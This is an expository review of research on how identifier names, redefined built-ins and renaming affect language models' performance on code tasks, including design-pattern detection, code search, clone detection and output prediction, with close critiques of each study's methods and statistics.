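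In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested language models on a more demanding change. Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions, as in the first line here.

```python
len, sum = sum, len
def average(prices):
    "Return the mean price."
    return len(prices) / sum(prices)
```

After the first line, `len` adds up the prices and `sum` counts them, so the function returns the mean. The usual body, `sum(prices) / len(prices)`, would now be wrong.

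This differs from plain renaming because the function's structure alone doesn't show which name counts and which one adds. The model has to use the first line to interpret the rest of the code, even though almost every Python program in its training data reinforces the names' usual meanings. A model that handles every ordinary renaming could still fail by overlooking that line.

The researchers took 1,000 functions from public Python projects, each of which had a description and used at least two built-in functions. For each one, they wrote a line that swapped two of the built-ins and prepared two bodies, the original and a version corrected for the swap. They then measured which body each model assigned a higher probability as a continuation. For every function, every model assigned a higher probability to the original body, which the swap had made wrong. All the models therefore scored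 zero, while guessing would score 50%.

In some families, the larger models favoured the wrong body more strongly. The correlation between size and loss (both on logarithmic scales) was 0.97 for the original GPT-3 models and 0.94 for both InstructGPT and Meta's OPT. Models trained mainly on code showed no clear trend, except for one family that improved with size but had only two members. Miceli-Barone and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlations are uncertain because each family had only a few sizes.

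The scoring method may have contributed to the result. A language model estimates which text usually comes next, and programmers almost never exchange `len` and `sum`, so a model might prefer the usual body even if it could follow the swap when asked. A second experiment gave chat models both versions and asked them to choose the correct one. Anthropic's Claude models of the time chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in less than 4%.

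### Redefinition tests on newer models

Later tests redefine other familiar terms. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave physical constants and units new values, and found that larger models were less accurate and more confident in their wrong answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested another kind of scaling, letting a model reason for longer, and found little decline on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for problems on which larger models do worse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had designed their test in that contest's format.

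The strongest models of 2026 follow a stated redefinition almost every time, at least in short questions. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on 1,244 items from the same contest, each of which redefines a familiar term. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. When the researchers removed the redefinition, the two OpenAI models went back to the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they were responding to what the text stated. These items don't involve writing Python, so the result isn't a score on the swap test, but it does make the near-total failure of 2023 a poor guide to current models.

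Models still sometimes fail on technical notation. In logic, AB normally means "A and B". *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) describes a question that redefines it as "A or B" and asks the model to simplify AB + A′B, where + means "or" and A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression is always true. GPT and Gemini models kept the standard meaning and answered B. Claude followed this definition but rejected another that redefined the operator NAND. These are individual cases, so they don't establish a failure rate.

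*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), the closest successor to the built-in swap, changes the operators of a small programming language. It gives the model the language's full rules and asks it to predict whether a program runs successfully. In one version, + means subtract and < means greater than. In another, unfamiliar symbols stand for the usual operations. The model has to look up the rules in both versions, but only the first uses symbols whose usual meanings conflict with those rules. Comparing the two can therefore separate a general difficulty with following definitions from interference by familiar meanings, much as comparing neutral and misleading names does for variables.

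### From the worst name to ordinary names

A single flipped answer proves that a model depends on names, but attack success rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary code triggers such a flip.

In the code2vec tests, a gradient search flipped the model's answer on 94% of methods, while random names flipped it on 66% with the same number of attempts. The search tried up to six names per method, two in the first round and then two more from each of those in the second. If every method were equally easy to flip and the attempts were independent, a *single* random name would need only about a 16% chance of success to produce that 66%, since 1 − 0.84⁶ ≈ 0.65. The chance would be higher if some methods flip easily and others hardly ever do. How fragile the network looks therefore depends on how many names the tester tries and how carefully they choose them.

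The most damaging names also tend to be specific to one program and one model. Yefet and colleagues found that their examples generally didn't carry over to other programs, and saw no significant evidence that they carried over between the two graph networks. A programmer is unlikely to choose such a name by accident, but an attacker who can query the model can search for one. *NameTrap* (2026) found that deliberately chosen names steered six current coding agents towards insecure code in 31.1% of attempts, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones.

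To estimate the risk in everyday use, a tester has to choose names without consulting the model and in the same proportions as programmers do. Shen and colleagues sample their replacement names instead of optimising them against the model under test, so they meet the first condition. Their misleading names don't meet the second, because few programmers would give a sorting function the name of a date-parsing function.

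## What happens when a model is trained on some names and tested on others?

A search for damaging names tests a model that has already been trained. If the model fails, the code may contain too little information once its names are gone, or the model may never have learned to use what remains. Researchers can separate these causes by training copies of one model on different versions of the same code and testing every copy on every version. Budiman and Minku (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Learn Structure or Names?* with models that recognise design patterns.

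### Design patterns and the three versions of the code

A *design pattern* is a standard solution to a common problem in software design. The Singleton pattern, for example, limits a program to one object of a certain class, such as a shared set of preferences. Here is a small Singleton in Java, first with ordinary names and then with random names in the format Budiman and Minku use.

```java
class Settings {
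    private static Settings instance = new Settings();
    private Settings() {}
    static Settings getInstance() { return instance; }
}
```

```java
class CLS_K7QD2 {
    private static CLS_K7QD2 VAR_M3XPA = new CLS_K7QD2();
    private CLS_K7QD2() {}
    static CLS_K7QD2 METH_DR4FT5() { return VAR_M3XPA; }
}
```

The third line of each version stops other classes from creating an object of this class, and the fourth gives them the existing one. These features make the class a Singleton, and renaming does not change them.

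Design patterns suit a renaming test because they consist of relationships, such as which class creates, calls or inherits from another. But programmers often put the pattern in the class name, as in `ReportBuilder` or `ShapeVisitor`. Budiman and Minku point out that a detector that relies on such names has little practical value. It is unnecessary when the names are right, and it will probably mislabel a class that is named after a pattern but implements it incorrectly.

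The examples come from *Feature-Based Software Design Pattern Detection* (Nazar, Aleti and Zheng, 2020). They are 1,300 Java files from 214 projects, with 100 files for each of 12 patterns and 100 that contain none of them. At least three people with Java experience labelled each file from its source code, so names may have influenced some of the labels too. Names can mislead on this task. Nazar and colleagues suspect that their own detector did badly on the Proxy pattern partly because network proxies share the word but need not follow the pattern.

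Budiman and Minku prepared each file in three versions:

- the original code, with its comments
- the code without comments
- the code without comments and with random names for classes, methods and variables.

They replaced each name with the same new name throughout a project. Prefixes on the new names still show whether each one belongs to a class, a method or a variable. They say the renamed code compiles and behaves as before, but they don't report compiling or testing it.

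### Five models and one set of splits

They tested five *encoders*, models that turn a text into a list of numbers for a classifier to use. Four of them, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeGPT, had been trained on code, while RoBERTa, included for comparison, had been trained on ordinary text. The encoders have between 124 and 220 million parameters, making them much smaller than current chatbots, but the researchers needed models they could retrain and inspect. They trained each encoder further on the labelled files, a step called *fine-tuning*, and then trained four standard classifiers on its output.

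For each experiment, they divided the files into ten parts, or *folds*, with the same mix of patterns in each. They trained on nine folds and tested on the tenth, rotating until every fold had served as the test set. They repeated this procedure ten times with new divisions.

All three versions of each file were in the same fold, so no model was tested on one version of a file after training on another. Each version's test set also contained the same files, so a difference between two scores can't come from one test set having easier files.

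### The train-by-test grid

The main score is the *G-mean*, which combines two rates. For a given pattern, *recall* is the share of its files that the model labels correctly, and *specificity* is the share of all other files that the model correctly keeps out of it. Then

G-mean = √(recall × specificity),

averaged over the 13 classes (12 patterns and "none"). Random guessing would score about 0.27.

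The full grid for CodeBERT, combined with a classifier called a support vector machine, looks like this.

| CodeBERT trained on | Tested on original code | Tested without comments | Tested on random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 0.973 | 0.968 | 0.514 |
| Code without comments | 0.949 | 0.979 | 0.565 |
| Random names | 0.754 | 0.826 | 0.867 |

In the top row, a near-perfect detector loses almost half its score when the names change. In the bottom right cell, an encoder trained on random names scored 0.867 on the same renamed files where the first model scored 0.514. So the renamed files still held much of the information needed to recognise the patterns, but the model trained on original code hadn't learned to use it.

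The other encoders behaved similarly. The table shows their results with the support vector machine as the classifier, except for RoBERTa, which uses a small neural network.

| Encoder | Original → original | Original → random | Random → random | Random → original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.973 | 0.514 | 0.867 | 0.754 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.974 | 0.497 | 0.877 | 0.805 |
| CodeT5 | 0.950 | 0.531 | 0.841 | 0.758 |
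| CodeGPT | 0.966 | 0.470 | 0.868 | 0.688 |
| RoBERTa | 0.953 | 0.419 | 0.687 | 0.538 |

Across all combinations in the main results, models trained on original code scored 0.93 to 0.97 on original code and 0.40 to 0.57 on random names. Models trained on random names scored 0.69 to 0.88 on random names and 0.52 to 0.81 on original code.

RoBERTa, which is not specialised for code, almost matched the code models when the original names were kept. When trained on random names, it fell well behind them. Specialised training on code apparently made little difference on this task until the original names were replaced.

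GraphCodeBERT's earlier training on data flow did not protect it when it was then trained on original code, and it scored slightly below CodeBERT on random names. When trained on random names instead, it had the best score of the five models and lost the least when tested on the original code.

The scores in the last column are lower even though original names should make the task easier, and a model that had learned to ignore names would at least do no worse. Names explain only part of the drop, as the middle column of CodeBERT's grid shows. Restoring the names without the comments lowered CodeBERT's score from 0.867 to 0.826, and restoring the comments as well lowered it to 0.754. Comments also lowered scores more than names did for every other encoder except CodeT5. Training on random names had left the models unprepared for comments as well as for ordinary names.

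### What a G-mean of 0.514 means

CodeBERT's score of 0.514 came with a specificity of 0.937. Squaring the score and dividing by the specificity gives the recall:

0.514² / 0.937 = 0.264 / 0.937 ≈ 0.28.

This estimate is approximate because the published figures are averages over classes. The same calculation gives a recall of about 0.95 on original code. After renaming, the model missed about 72 of every 100 files that had a pattern, up from about 5, but it wrongly assigned the pattern to only about 6% of the files that lacked it.

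Budiman and Minku conclude that the models mainly fail by missing patterns, rather than by seeing patterns that aren't there. The recall supports the first half of this, but the specificity can't support the second. The model has to give each file exactly one of 13 labels, so every file it misses in one class becomes a false alarm in another. Each class has 100 files and there are 1,200 outside it, which spreads the false alarms thinly:

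average specificity = 1 − (1 − average recall) / 12.

With a recall of 0.28, this gives an average specificity of 0.94, whichever wrong labels the model chose. Random guessing would give 0.92. A false alarm rate of 6.3% on 1,200 files is about 76 false alarms per class, compared with 28 correct answers, so a label from this model would be right only about a quarter of the time. Some of the false alarms may be files that the model moved to "none", a fairly harmless mistake, but average specificity doesn't measure how many.

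Recall also varied by pattern. Builder, Facade and Proxy kept moderate recall after renaming, but Factory Method and Decorator had low recall with every encoder.

### How much weight the names carried

The grid shows that changing the names changes the model's answers. Budiman and Minku used *Shapley values* to estimate how much each token in a file contributed to the model's output. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among the players who produced it.

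Suppose a file has just two tokens, `Singleton` and `static`. The model gives the Singleton label a probability of 0.1 with both tokens hidden, 0.8 with only `Singleton` visible, 0.3 with only `static` visible and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing `Singleton` first adds 0.7 and revealing it second adds 0.6, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. The Shapley value of `static` is the average of 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.15. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and the name `Singleton` accounts for 0.65/0.80, or 81%, of it.

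For M tokens, the value of token i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where S runs over every set of tokens without i, and f(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are visible. A file of 512 tokens has 2⁵¹² such combinations of visible and hidden tokens, so the researchers estimated the values from a small sample. They replaced the hidden tokens with tokens from other files and fitted a simple weighted formula to the results. Then they added up the sizes of the values for tokens in names and for all other tokens.

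Names received 86% to 89% of the total weight in the original code, depending on the encoder. Their share was 78% or 79% without comments, and 47% to 52% in models trained and examined on random names. In the individual Builder and Singleton files that the researchers plotted, most of the weight fell on repeated uses of the pattern's own name. In an Abstract Factory file, words such as `abstract` and `public` also received weight, but the class name received the most.

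These percentages are much less certain than the grid. The researchers sampled only 30 combinations for each file, which is very few for up to 512 tokens, although they repeated the procedure with five random seeds. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to such settings and that some tokens don't clearly belong to either group. The second group is also broader than its label, "structure," because it includes punctuation and quoted text.

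The totals have two further problems. The group with more tokens has more values to add up, and Budiman and Minku don't correct for this, so a share of one half could mean only that about half the tokens belonged to names. They also explained the models' answers on the same files they used for training, where a model may rely on names it has memorised. The exact shares are therefore less reliable than the large fall from original to random names, which is probably real because it appeared for every encoder and almost every pattern was close to the average.

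### Comments, repeated names and cut-off files

The version with random names also has no comments, so it differs from the original code in two ways. Budiman and Minku therefore include a version that lacks only the comments. CodeBERT trained on original code scored almost the same without comments (0.968) as with them (0.973). When the researchers removed comments from the training files too, so that only the names differed between training and testing, the score still fell from 0.979 to 0.565, a drop that comments can't explain.

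A more serious problem is that the random names repeat across files. Each name has the same replacement throughout a project, and the folds split the data by file rather than by project, so the same random string can appear in both the training set and the test set. Nazar and colleagues also gave the same label to every file that takes part in a pattern. A model could therefore learn that files mentioning `CLS_K7QD2` are usually Visitors, and label a test file correctly without using its structure.

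Budiman and Minku acknowledge that some random names recur across the folds, and that this helps models trained on random names. The score of 0.867 therefore probably overestimates what a model can do from structure alone. The 0.514 score doesn't have this problem, since a model trained on original code had never seen the random names. Keeping all of a project's files on the same side of the split would remove the overlap, but Budiman and Minku leave tests across projects to future work.

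They don't discuss the length of the new names. The models read at most 512 tokens, and a string like `METH_DR4FT5` usually takes more tokens than a familiar name like `getInstance`. Renaming may therefore push the end of a file, and part of the pattern with it, past that limit. This could explain some of the gap between 0.973 and 0.867, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between 0.867 and 0.514, because both of those scores come from the same renamed files, cut off at the same place.

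Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, measured the effect of such cuts on a related task, deciding whether two programs do the same thing. They rewrote Java programs from a programming contest in many ways, most of them unrelated to names. Cutting off code added errors, but many occurred without it. CodeBERT reversed 15.8% of its correct "same" answers when the rewrite pushed the program over the length limit, and 8.8% in comparable cases where the program still fitted.

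### Code search across separate projects

In code search, a user describes a function in English and a model ranks pieces of code by how well they fit the description. In *CLARC*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this with 1,245 test functions in C and C++. Language models wrote the descriptions, with instructions to leave out the names in the code. A simple keyword search ranked the right function first at most about 10% of the time, so matching words in the query to words in the code is not enough to do well.

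The benchmark has versions with neutral names and with random names. Renaming lowered accuracy more for functions that use data types defined by the project. For functions that need only the C and C++ standard libraries, the commercial model Voyage-code-3 ranked the right one first in 81.0% of searches with the original names, 76.1% with neutral names and 72.7% with random names. For functions that use project-defined types, the figures were 85.9%, 68.2% and 56.8%. An OpenAI model fell from 71.9% to 19.2% on this second group when the names were random. The name of a custom type often describes the data, and the function's own code may give few other clues.

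Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on each version, which gives a second train-by-test grid. They took the training functions from 99 projects and the test functions from 45 others, so this grid avoids the overlap between training and test projects. The table shows CodeT5+, a successor to CodeT5, on functions that need only standard libraries. The score is the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, multiplied by 100. A model that always put the right answer second would score 50.

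| CodeT5+ fine-tuned on | Original names | Neutral names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 58.8 | 40.2 | 29.5 |
| Original names | 76.5 | 70.2 | 50.7 |
| Neutral names | 74.5 | 72.7 | 52.3 |
| Random names | 75.9 | 70.0 | 60.9 |

Training on random names helped here too, raising the score on random names from 50.7 to 60.9, but this closed only about 40% of the gap to 76.5, compared with about 77% for CodeBERT in the design-pattern grid. Repeated random names may account for some of the difference, though the tasks and scores also differ. In code search, removing the names also removes words that would have connected the code to the query, and training can't restore them.

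Even after fine-tuning on random names, CodeT5+ scored higher with the original names (75.9) than without them (60.9). This is the reverse of the design-pattern result. The model's earlier training had presumably taught it what ordinary names mean, and fine-tuning didn't erase this.

The other model, OASIS, started with higher scores than CodeT5+, but the same fine-tuning on random names lowered its score on random names from 78.7 to 77.2 for standard-library functions and from 60.2 to 45.4 for functions with custom types. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning isn't enough to remove the dependence on names.

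### Why clone detection gives different results

Two pieces of code that do the same job are called *clones*, and recognising them is called *clone detection*. In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared clone detection with code search. They fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT separately on each renamed version of the data and tested it on the same version, so the model had already trained on code renamed in the same way.

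When variables, functions and function calls were all given random names, the mean reciprocal rank on Java code search fell from 70.4 to 17.4. On clone detection, the *F1 score*, which balances how many clones the model finds against how many of its finds are correct, fell only from 94.9 to 86.8. The original scores come from GraphCodeBERT's own paper rather than a new run, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the two tasks is too large for that to matter. Search queries are in English, and names are the main English left in code without comments, whereas a clone detector compares code with code and can match the operations instead.

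The search results also show that one kind of name can make up for the loss of another. Replacing only variable names lowered performance by 2.6 points, replacing only the names in function definitions lowered it by 9.5, and replacing only the names in function calls lowered it by 0.5. These drops add up to less than 13 points, but replacing all the names together lowered performance by 53.

Clone detectors trained only on original names can fail badly when those names change. Xu and colleagues renamed 15 identifiers in one contest program, for example changing `numCases` to `lie` and `caseNum` to `nPeeks`. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT had each recognised the original program as a clone of 21 others, but after the renaming, neither model matched it to any of them. The researchers picked this one program as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

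As with code2vec, names were one of several weaknesses. On a collection of student programs in C, rewriting constants, such as replacing 5 with (2+3), hurt the detectors' performance more than changing any other part of the code. This held for all nine trained detectors that could be tested.

Inoue (2026), in *Impact of Identifier Names and Syntactic Similarity on LLM-Based Type-4 Clone Detection*, found almost no benefit from names. This master's thesis from Osaka University tested six language models from 2025 or earlier on 2,194 pairs of short Java methods, using plain instructions and no fine-tuning. Inoue replaced method, argument and variable names with neutral ones. Other researchers had already run tests and checked the pairs by hand to confirm which were clones, so the labels are unusually reliable.

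| Model | F1 with original names | F1 with neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Phi-4 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| CodeLlama | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| CodeGemma | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Only Gemma 3 did worse without the original names. For most of the other models, the method names hurt performance the most, because two methods with similar names can do different things. Inoue took code with all names neutralized, restored only the method names, and compared GPT-4.1's answers before and after. Among the pairs that weren't clones, 94 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The pairs that GPT-4.1 newly got wrong had more similar names on average than those it still got right.

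When the true clones are also counted, restoring the method names changed 211 of GPT-4.1's 2,194 answers, nearly 10%, but its F1 score changed by only 0.02.

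## Do names matter when the task is to predict what a program outputs?

Names can be useful in code search and clone detection, but not in predicting a program's output, because the code and the input determine the answer. A tester can check that answer by running the program. Here is a function that finds the largest number in a list, first with accurate names and then with misleading ones.

```python
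def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number > best:
            best = number
    return best
```

```python
def add_up(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > total:
            total = price
    return total
```

For the list [4, 11, 6], tracing `add_up` by hand gives the following.

| `price` | Is `price > total`? | `total` afterwards |
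|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 4 |
| 11 | yes | 11 |
| 6 | no | 11 |

The function returns 11, as `largest` does, although its names suggest 21. A model that answers 21 has probably relied on the names instead of the code. Accurate names can also hide a model's failure to trace the code. A model could get 11 for `largest` by reading the function's name and picking the biggest number, without following the loop.

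A tester who compares summaries has to decide how much of a change is acceptable, whereas a predicted output is simply right or wrong.

### Familiar names that don't fit

Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 Python functions generated by Code Llama, an older Meta model. The functions are 3 to 13 lines long, according to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026). Each tested model receives a function and an input, and completes a line such as `assert f(17) == ??`.

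The researchers replaced every name with a familiar one chosen at random from real Python projects, so a drop in performance can't be due to unfamiliar random strings.

All 14 models did worse after the renaming, by an average of 4.3 percentage points, or 2.8 points without GPT-5.2. The table shows nine of the models, with drops calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Original names | New names | Drop |
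|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 66.1% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.1% | 61.3% | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 62.6% | 61.5% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 48.9% | 47.0% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 34.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.5% | 16.0% | 6.5 |

Only six of the 14 drops were statistically significant under McNemar's test. It is unlikely that all 14 scores would fall by chance alone, but the models were tested on the same set of renamed programs, so an unlucky choice of names would have affected all of them.

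CRUXEval may understate the effect of names because it calls its functions `f`. A function's name is usually the best clue to what it does, so renaming removed less information than it would have from code with descriptive function names. The drop might have been bigger if the functions had names like `largest` or `makeSmallestPalindrome`.

### Why did GPT-5.2 lose 23 points?

GPT-5.2 lost about as much when the researchers left the names alone and changed something else.

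| What changed | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.2% |
| The names | 75.8% |
| The syntax, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops | 76.4% |
| The inputs | 79.6% |
| The instructions in the prompt | 76.2% |

The last two rows cover 684 of the programs, on which the unchanged test gave 99.1%. In the bottom row, the programs, names and inputs are the original ones, and only the prompt differs. It tells the model to track the type of each variable and to report an error if the code would raise one. So the drop has little to do with names in particular, and the 99% score still needs explaining.

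One explanation is that GPT-5.2 had memorised the benchmark. CRUXEval dates from 2024, and OpenAI's page on the model, *GPT-5.2*, gives a knowledge cutoff of August 2025. The model might recall the answer when everything matches its training data, and otherwise work it out with 76% to 80% accuracy. But it's hard to see why new instructions would disrupt this recall when the function and the input were unchanged. The new instructions did make GPT-5.2 predict errors that don't occur, but only in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

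The models' settings also matter. Spiess and colleagues used each commercial model's defaults, as many developers do. Users can set how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists this model's default as "none". The guide suggests asking the model to outline its steps when reasoning is off, but CRUXEval's standard prompt forbids any extra output, so GPT-5.2 had to state each result without working anything out in writing.

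The other two commercial models did reason. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists the default reasoning level for Gemini 3 as "high", and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* lists it for GPT-5 as "medium", which presumably applies to GPT-5 Nano as well. Both models kept nearly all their accuracy after renaming and lost almost none when the inputs changed. Spiess and colleagues were surprised that the small GPT-5 Nano was more robust than GPT-5.2, and suggested that OpenAI may have compressed the smaller model in a way that reduces overfitting. The difference in default reasoning seems a simpler explanation.

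A model that answers immediately could plausibly score in the high seventies on this test. The default settings can't explain the 99% on the unchanged benchmark, unless that run somehow used different ones. The scores give a small sign that the runs weren't identical. A score of 75.75% is exactly 606 out of 800, but no whole number out of 800 gives the reported 99.24%, so the original run must have left some programs out. Those few programs couldn't account for the 23-point gap, but the original test would be worth repeating with reasoning explicitly switched off. If GPT-5.2 still scored 99%, memorisation would be the likely reason, but I would expect something closer to 80%.

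 That result would point to the settings instead.

### Four kinds of names on harder programs

Le and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on longer programs. They kept only programs with many branches from two benchmarks, which left 37 Python classes from ClassEval and 96 programming contest solutions from LiveCodeBench. Each model had to work through the code step by step, and the researchers ran every program five times.

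They replaced the names in four ways. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models.

| Names | Example | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Neutral | `method1`, `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Look-alike | long strings of near-identical characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| From an unrelated field | `adrenaline_fd` | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading | `compute_max` for a function that adds | 81.1% | 87.2% |

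Look-alike names hurt performance the most on both benchmarks, and misleading names hurt it the least on LiveCodeBench. This suggests that the wrong meanings carried by misleading names were not the main problem. A model could fail on look-alike names by mixing up the variables, even if it paid no attention to what names mean.

The ClassEval results are fragile because each program counts for 2.7 points, so the average drop of 3.7 points with neutral names amounts to about one and a half programs. Results for individual models also vary a lot. With neutral names, Llama 4 rose from 81.1% to 83.4% on ClassEval but fell from 80.2% to 65.3% on LiveCodeBench. Renaming harmed summaries of ClassEval code much more than it harmed these predictions.

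Neutral names hurt performance more on LiveCodeBench, even though its variable names are typically only about two characters long and describe very little. Le and colleagues suspected that the original names were helping models recall memorised answers. To test this, they gave each program a new input with a different correct output and counted how often a model still gave the old output. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, where a match could easily be a coincidence.

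On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 programs with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. Llama 4 did so for 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek V3 never did. This is good evidence that some models had memorised some answers, and that the names helped to trigger them.

Reduced recall doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy, however. Misleading names reduced GPT-4o's recall the most but lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points. Look-alike names reduced recall less but lowered accuracy by 14.2 points. DeepSeek V3 showed no recall on LiveCodeBench, yet look-alike names lowered its accuracy there by 7.5 points.

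### Right answers and right reasoning

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested nine models on CRUXEval and 479 LiveCodeBench programs. A later revision includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Renaming variables raised the scores of eight of the nine models on both benchmarks. The reported drops of up to 70 points come from *loop unrolling*, which writes out the last one or two passes of a loop separately.

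Even the 70-point drops may be at least partly an artifact of scoring. After unrolling, GPT-5.2 scored 29.0% on LiveCodeBench and Gemini 3 scored 29.6%. These are percentages of all the programs in the benchmark, including those with no suitable loop to unroll. If those programs count as failures, no model can score above the share of programs that have a suitable loop. Such a ceiling could explain why two strong models scored within a point of each other.

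The gains from renaming are probably also an effect of the scoring. The researchers made up to two renamed copies of each program, renaming one item at a time, for example changing `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`. They counted the distinct programs with a correct prediction, so a second copy seems to have given the model a second chance. A model with an independent 48% chance on each copy would get at least one right 73% of the time (1 − 0.52² ≈ 0.73). SemCoder, a small model trained to explain how code runs, rose from 48.0% to 62.4%, a smaller gain than luck alone could produce.

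Gemini 3 was the exception. It fell from 100% to 68.1% on LiveCodeBench, and on CRUXEval the two studies give almost opposite results.

| Study, on CRUXEval | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spiess and colleagues | 99.2% → 75.8% | 99.2% → 98.4% |
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | 86.0% → 87.0% | 76.8% → 66.2% |

The tests differed in several ways. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked for an explanation of up to 1,000 tokens, told the model when it was wrong, and allowed up to five attempts within five minutes. The chance to explain may be why GPT-5.2 no longer lost accuracy after renaming. It scored only 86.0% on the original programs even with several attempts, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the benchmark's answers.

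Gemini 3's results look unstable for a reason other than the names. It solved 14.4% of the CRUXEval programs only after renaming. Since its score fell by 10.5 points, about 25% of the programs must have gone from right to wrong, so nearly 40% of its results changed in total. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives about 6%. A model that depended on helpful names should mostly lose correct answers after renaming, but Gemini 3 also gained many. The five-minute limit might be the cause, since Gemini 3 reasons at length by default, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

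The study also checked whether correct answers came with correct reasoning. Experienced programmers read the explanation for every correct LiveCodeBench answer without knowing which model wrote it. They judged the reasoning flawed in 55.1% of Llama 3.2's correct answers, 50.0% of Mistral's and 10.3% of Qwen2.5-Coder's. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the figure was 0.2%.

One of the programs checks whether a string consists of the first letters of a list of words. For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", it returns False, because the first letters are "aa". Mistral correctly answered False, but explained that "apple" doesn't begin with "a". A test that checks only outputs would mark this correct. The programmers judged explanations of the original code, so their labels don't show whether renaming makes the reasoning worse.

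### Does written reasoning help?

Working through a program in writing should make names less important. Once a model has written that `total` is 11, it can compare 11 with the next price without considering what "total" means. But it can still go wrong if it describes a step based on the variable's name, such as by writing that the loop "adds 6 to the total" when the code compares the two numbers.

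Spiess and colleagues tested three pairs of models, each consisting of an older model and a version of it with extra training in written reasoning. This training raised accuracy on the original programs by 26 to 28 points, but it didn't consistently reduce the drop in accuracy from renaming. The drop grew from 1.1 to 4.5 points in the smallest pair and from 3.3 to 4.9 in the largest, but shrank from 2.6 to 1.1 in the other.

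The type of name seems to matter more. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tested seven small models, using many prompts, on 20 short Python and JavaScript functions that an earlier study had given to 50 computer science students. The table shows the students and the two most accurate models, both of which reason in writing.

| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
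|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |

Removing descriptive names barely lowered these two models' accuracy, but misleading names lowered it by 11 to 12 points. One would expect this from models that can trace code but sometimes rely on a name even when the code contradicts it. For DeepSeek, most of the drop was in JavaScript, where misleading names lowered accuracy from 58% to 38%, compared with 70% to 65% in Python. With only ten functions in each language, a few unusually confusing ones could be responsible.

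Both models needed tokens to reason, and their accuracy collapsed when prompts allowed very few. But asking for more careful reasoning didn't help them handle misleading names. A prompt that asked for a line-by-line simulation and included a worked example raised SmolLM3's accuracy on the original names from 25% to 55%, but left it at 25% on misleading names. With the same prompt, DeepSeek scored 65% on original names and 45% on misleading ones, compared with 70% and 55% with a plain request. Each figure comes from 20 functions, so one function changes it by 5 percentage points.

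The models also didn't reason noticeably longer when the names were misleading. In a larger set of 50 programs, correct answers took an average of 925 tokens of reasoning with uninformative names and 962 with misleading names, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Conflicts between name and code apparently didn't lead the models to check their work.

The newest model in any of these renaming experiments is GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen used small models that are weaker still, and the 11- to 12-point drops they found may not occur in current models. A useful test of a current model would run the same programs with both neutral and misleading names, at several reasoning settings, and record how much reasoning the model produced.

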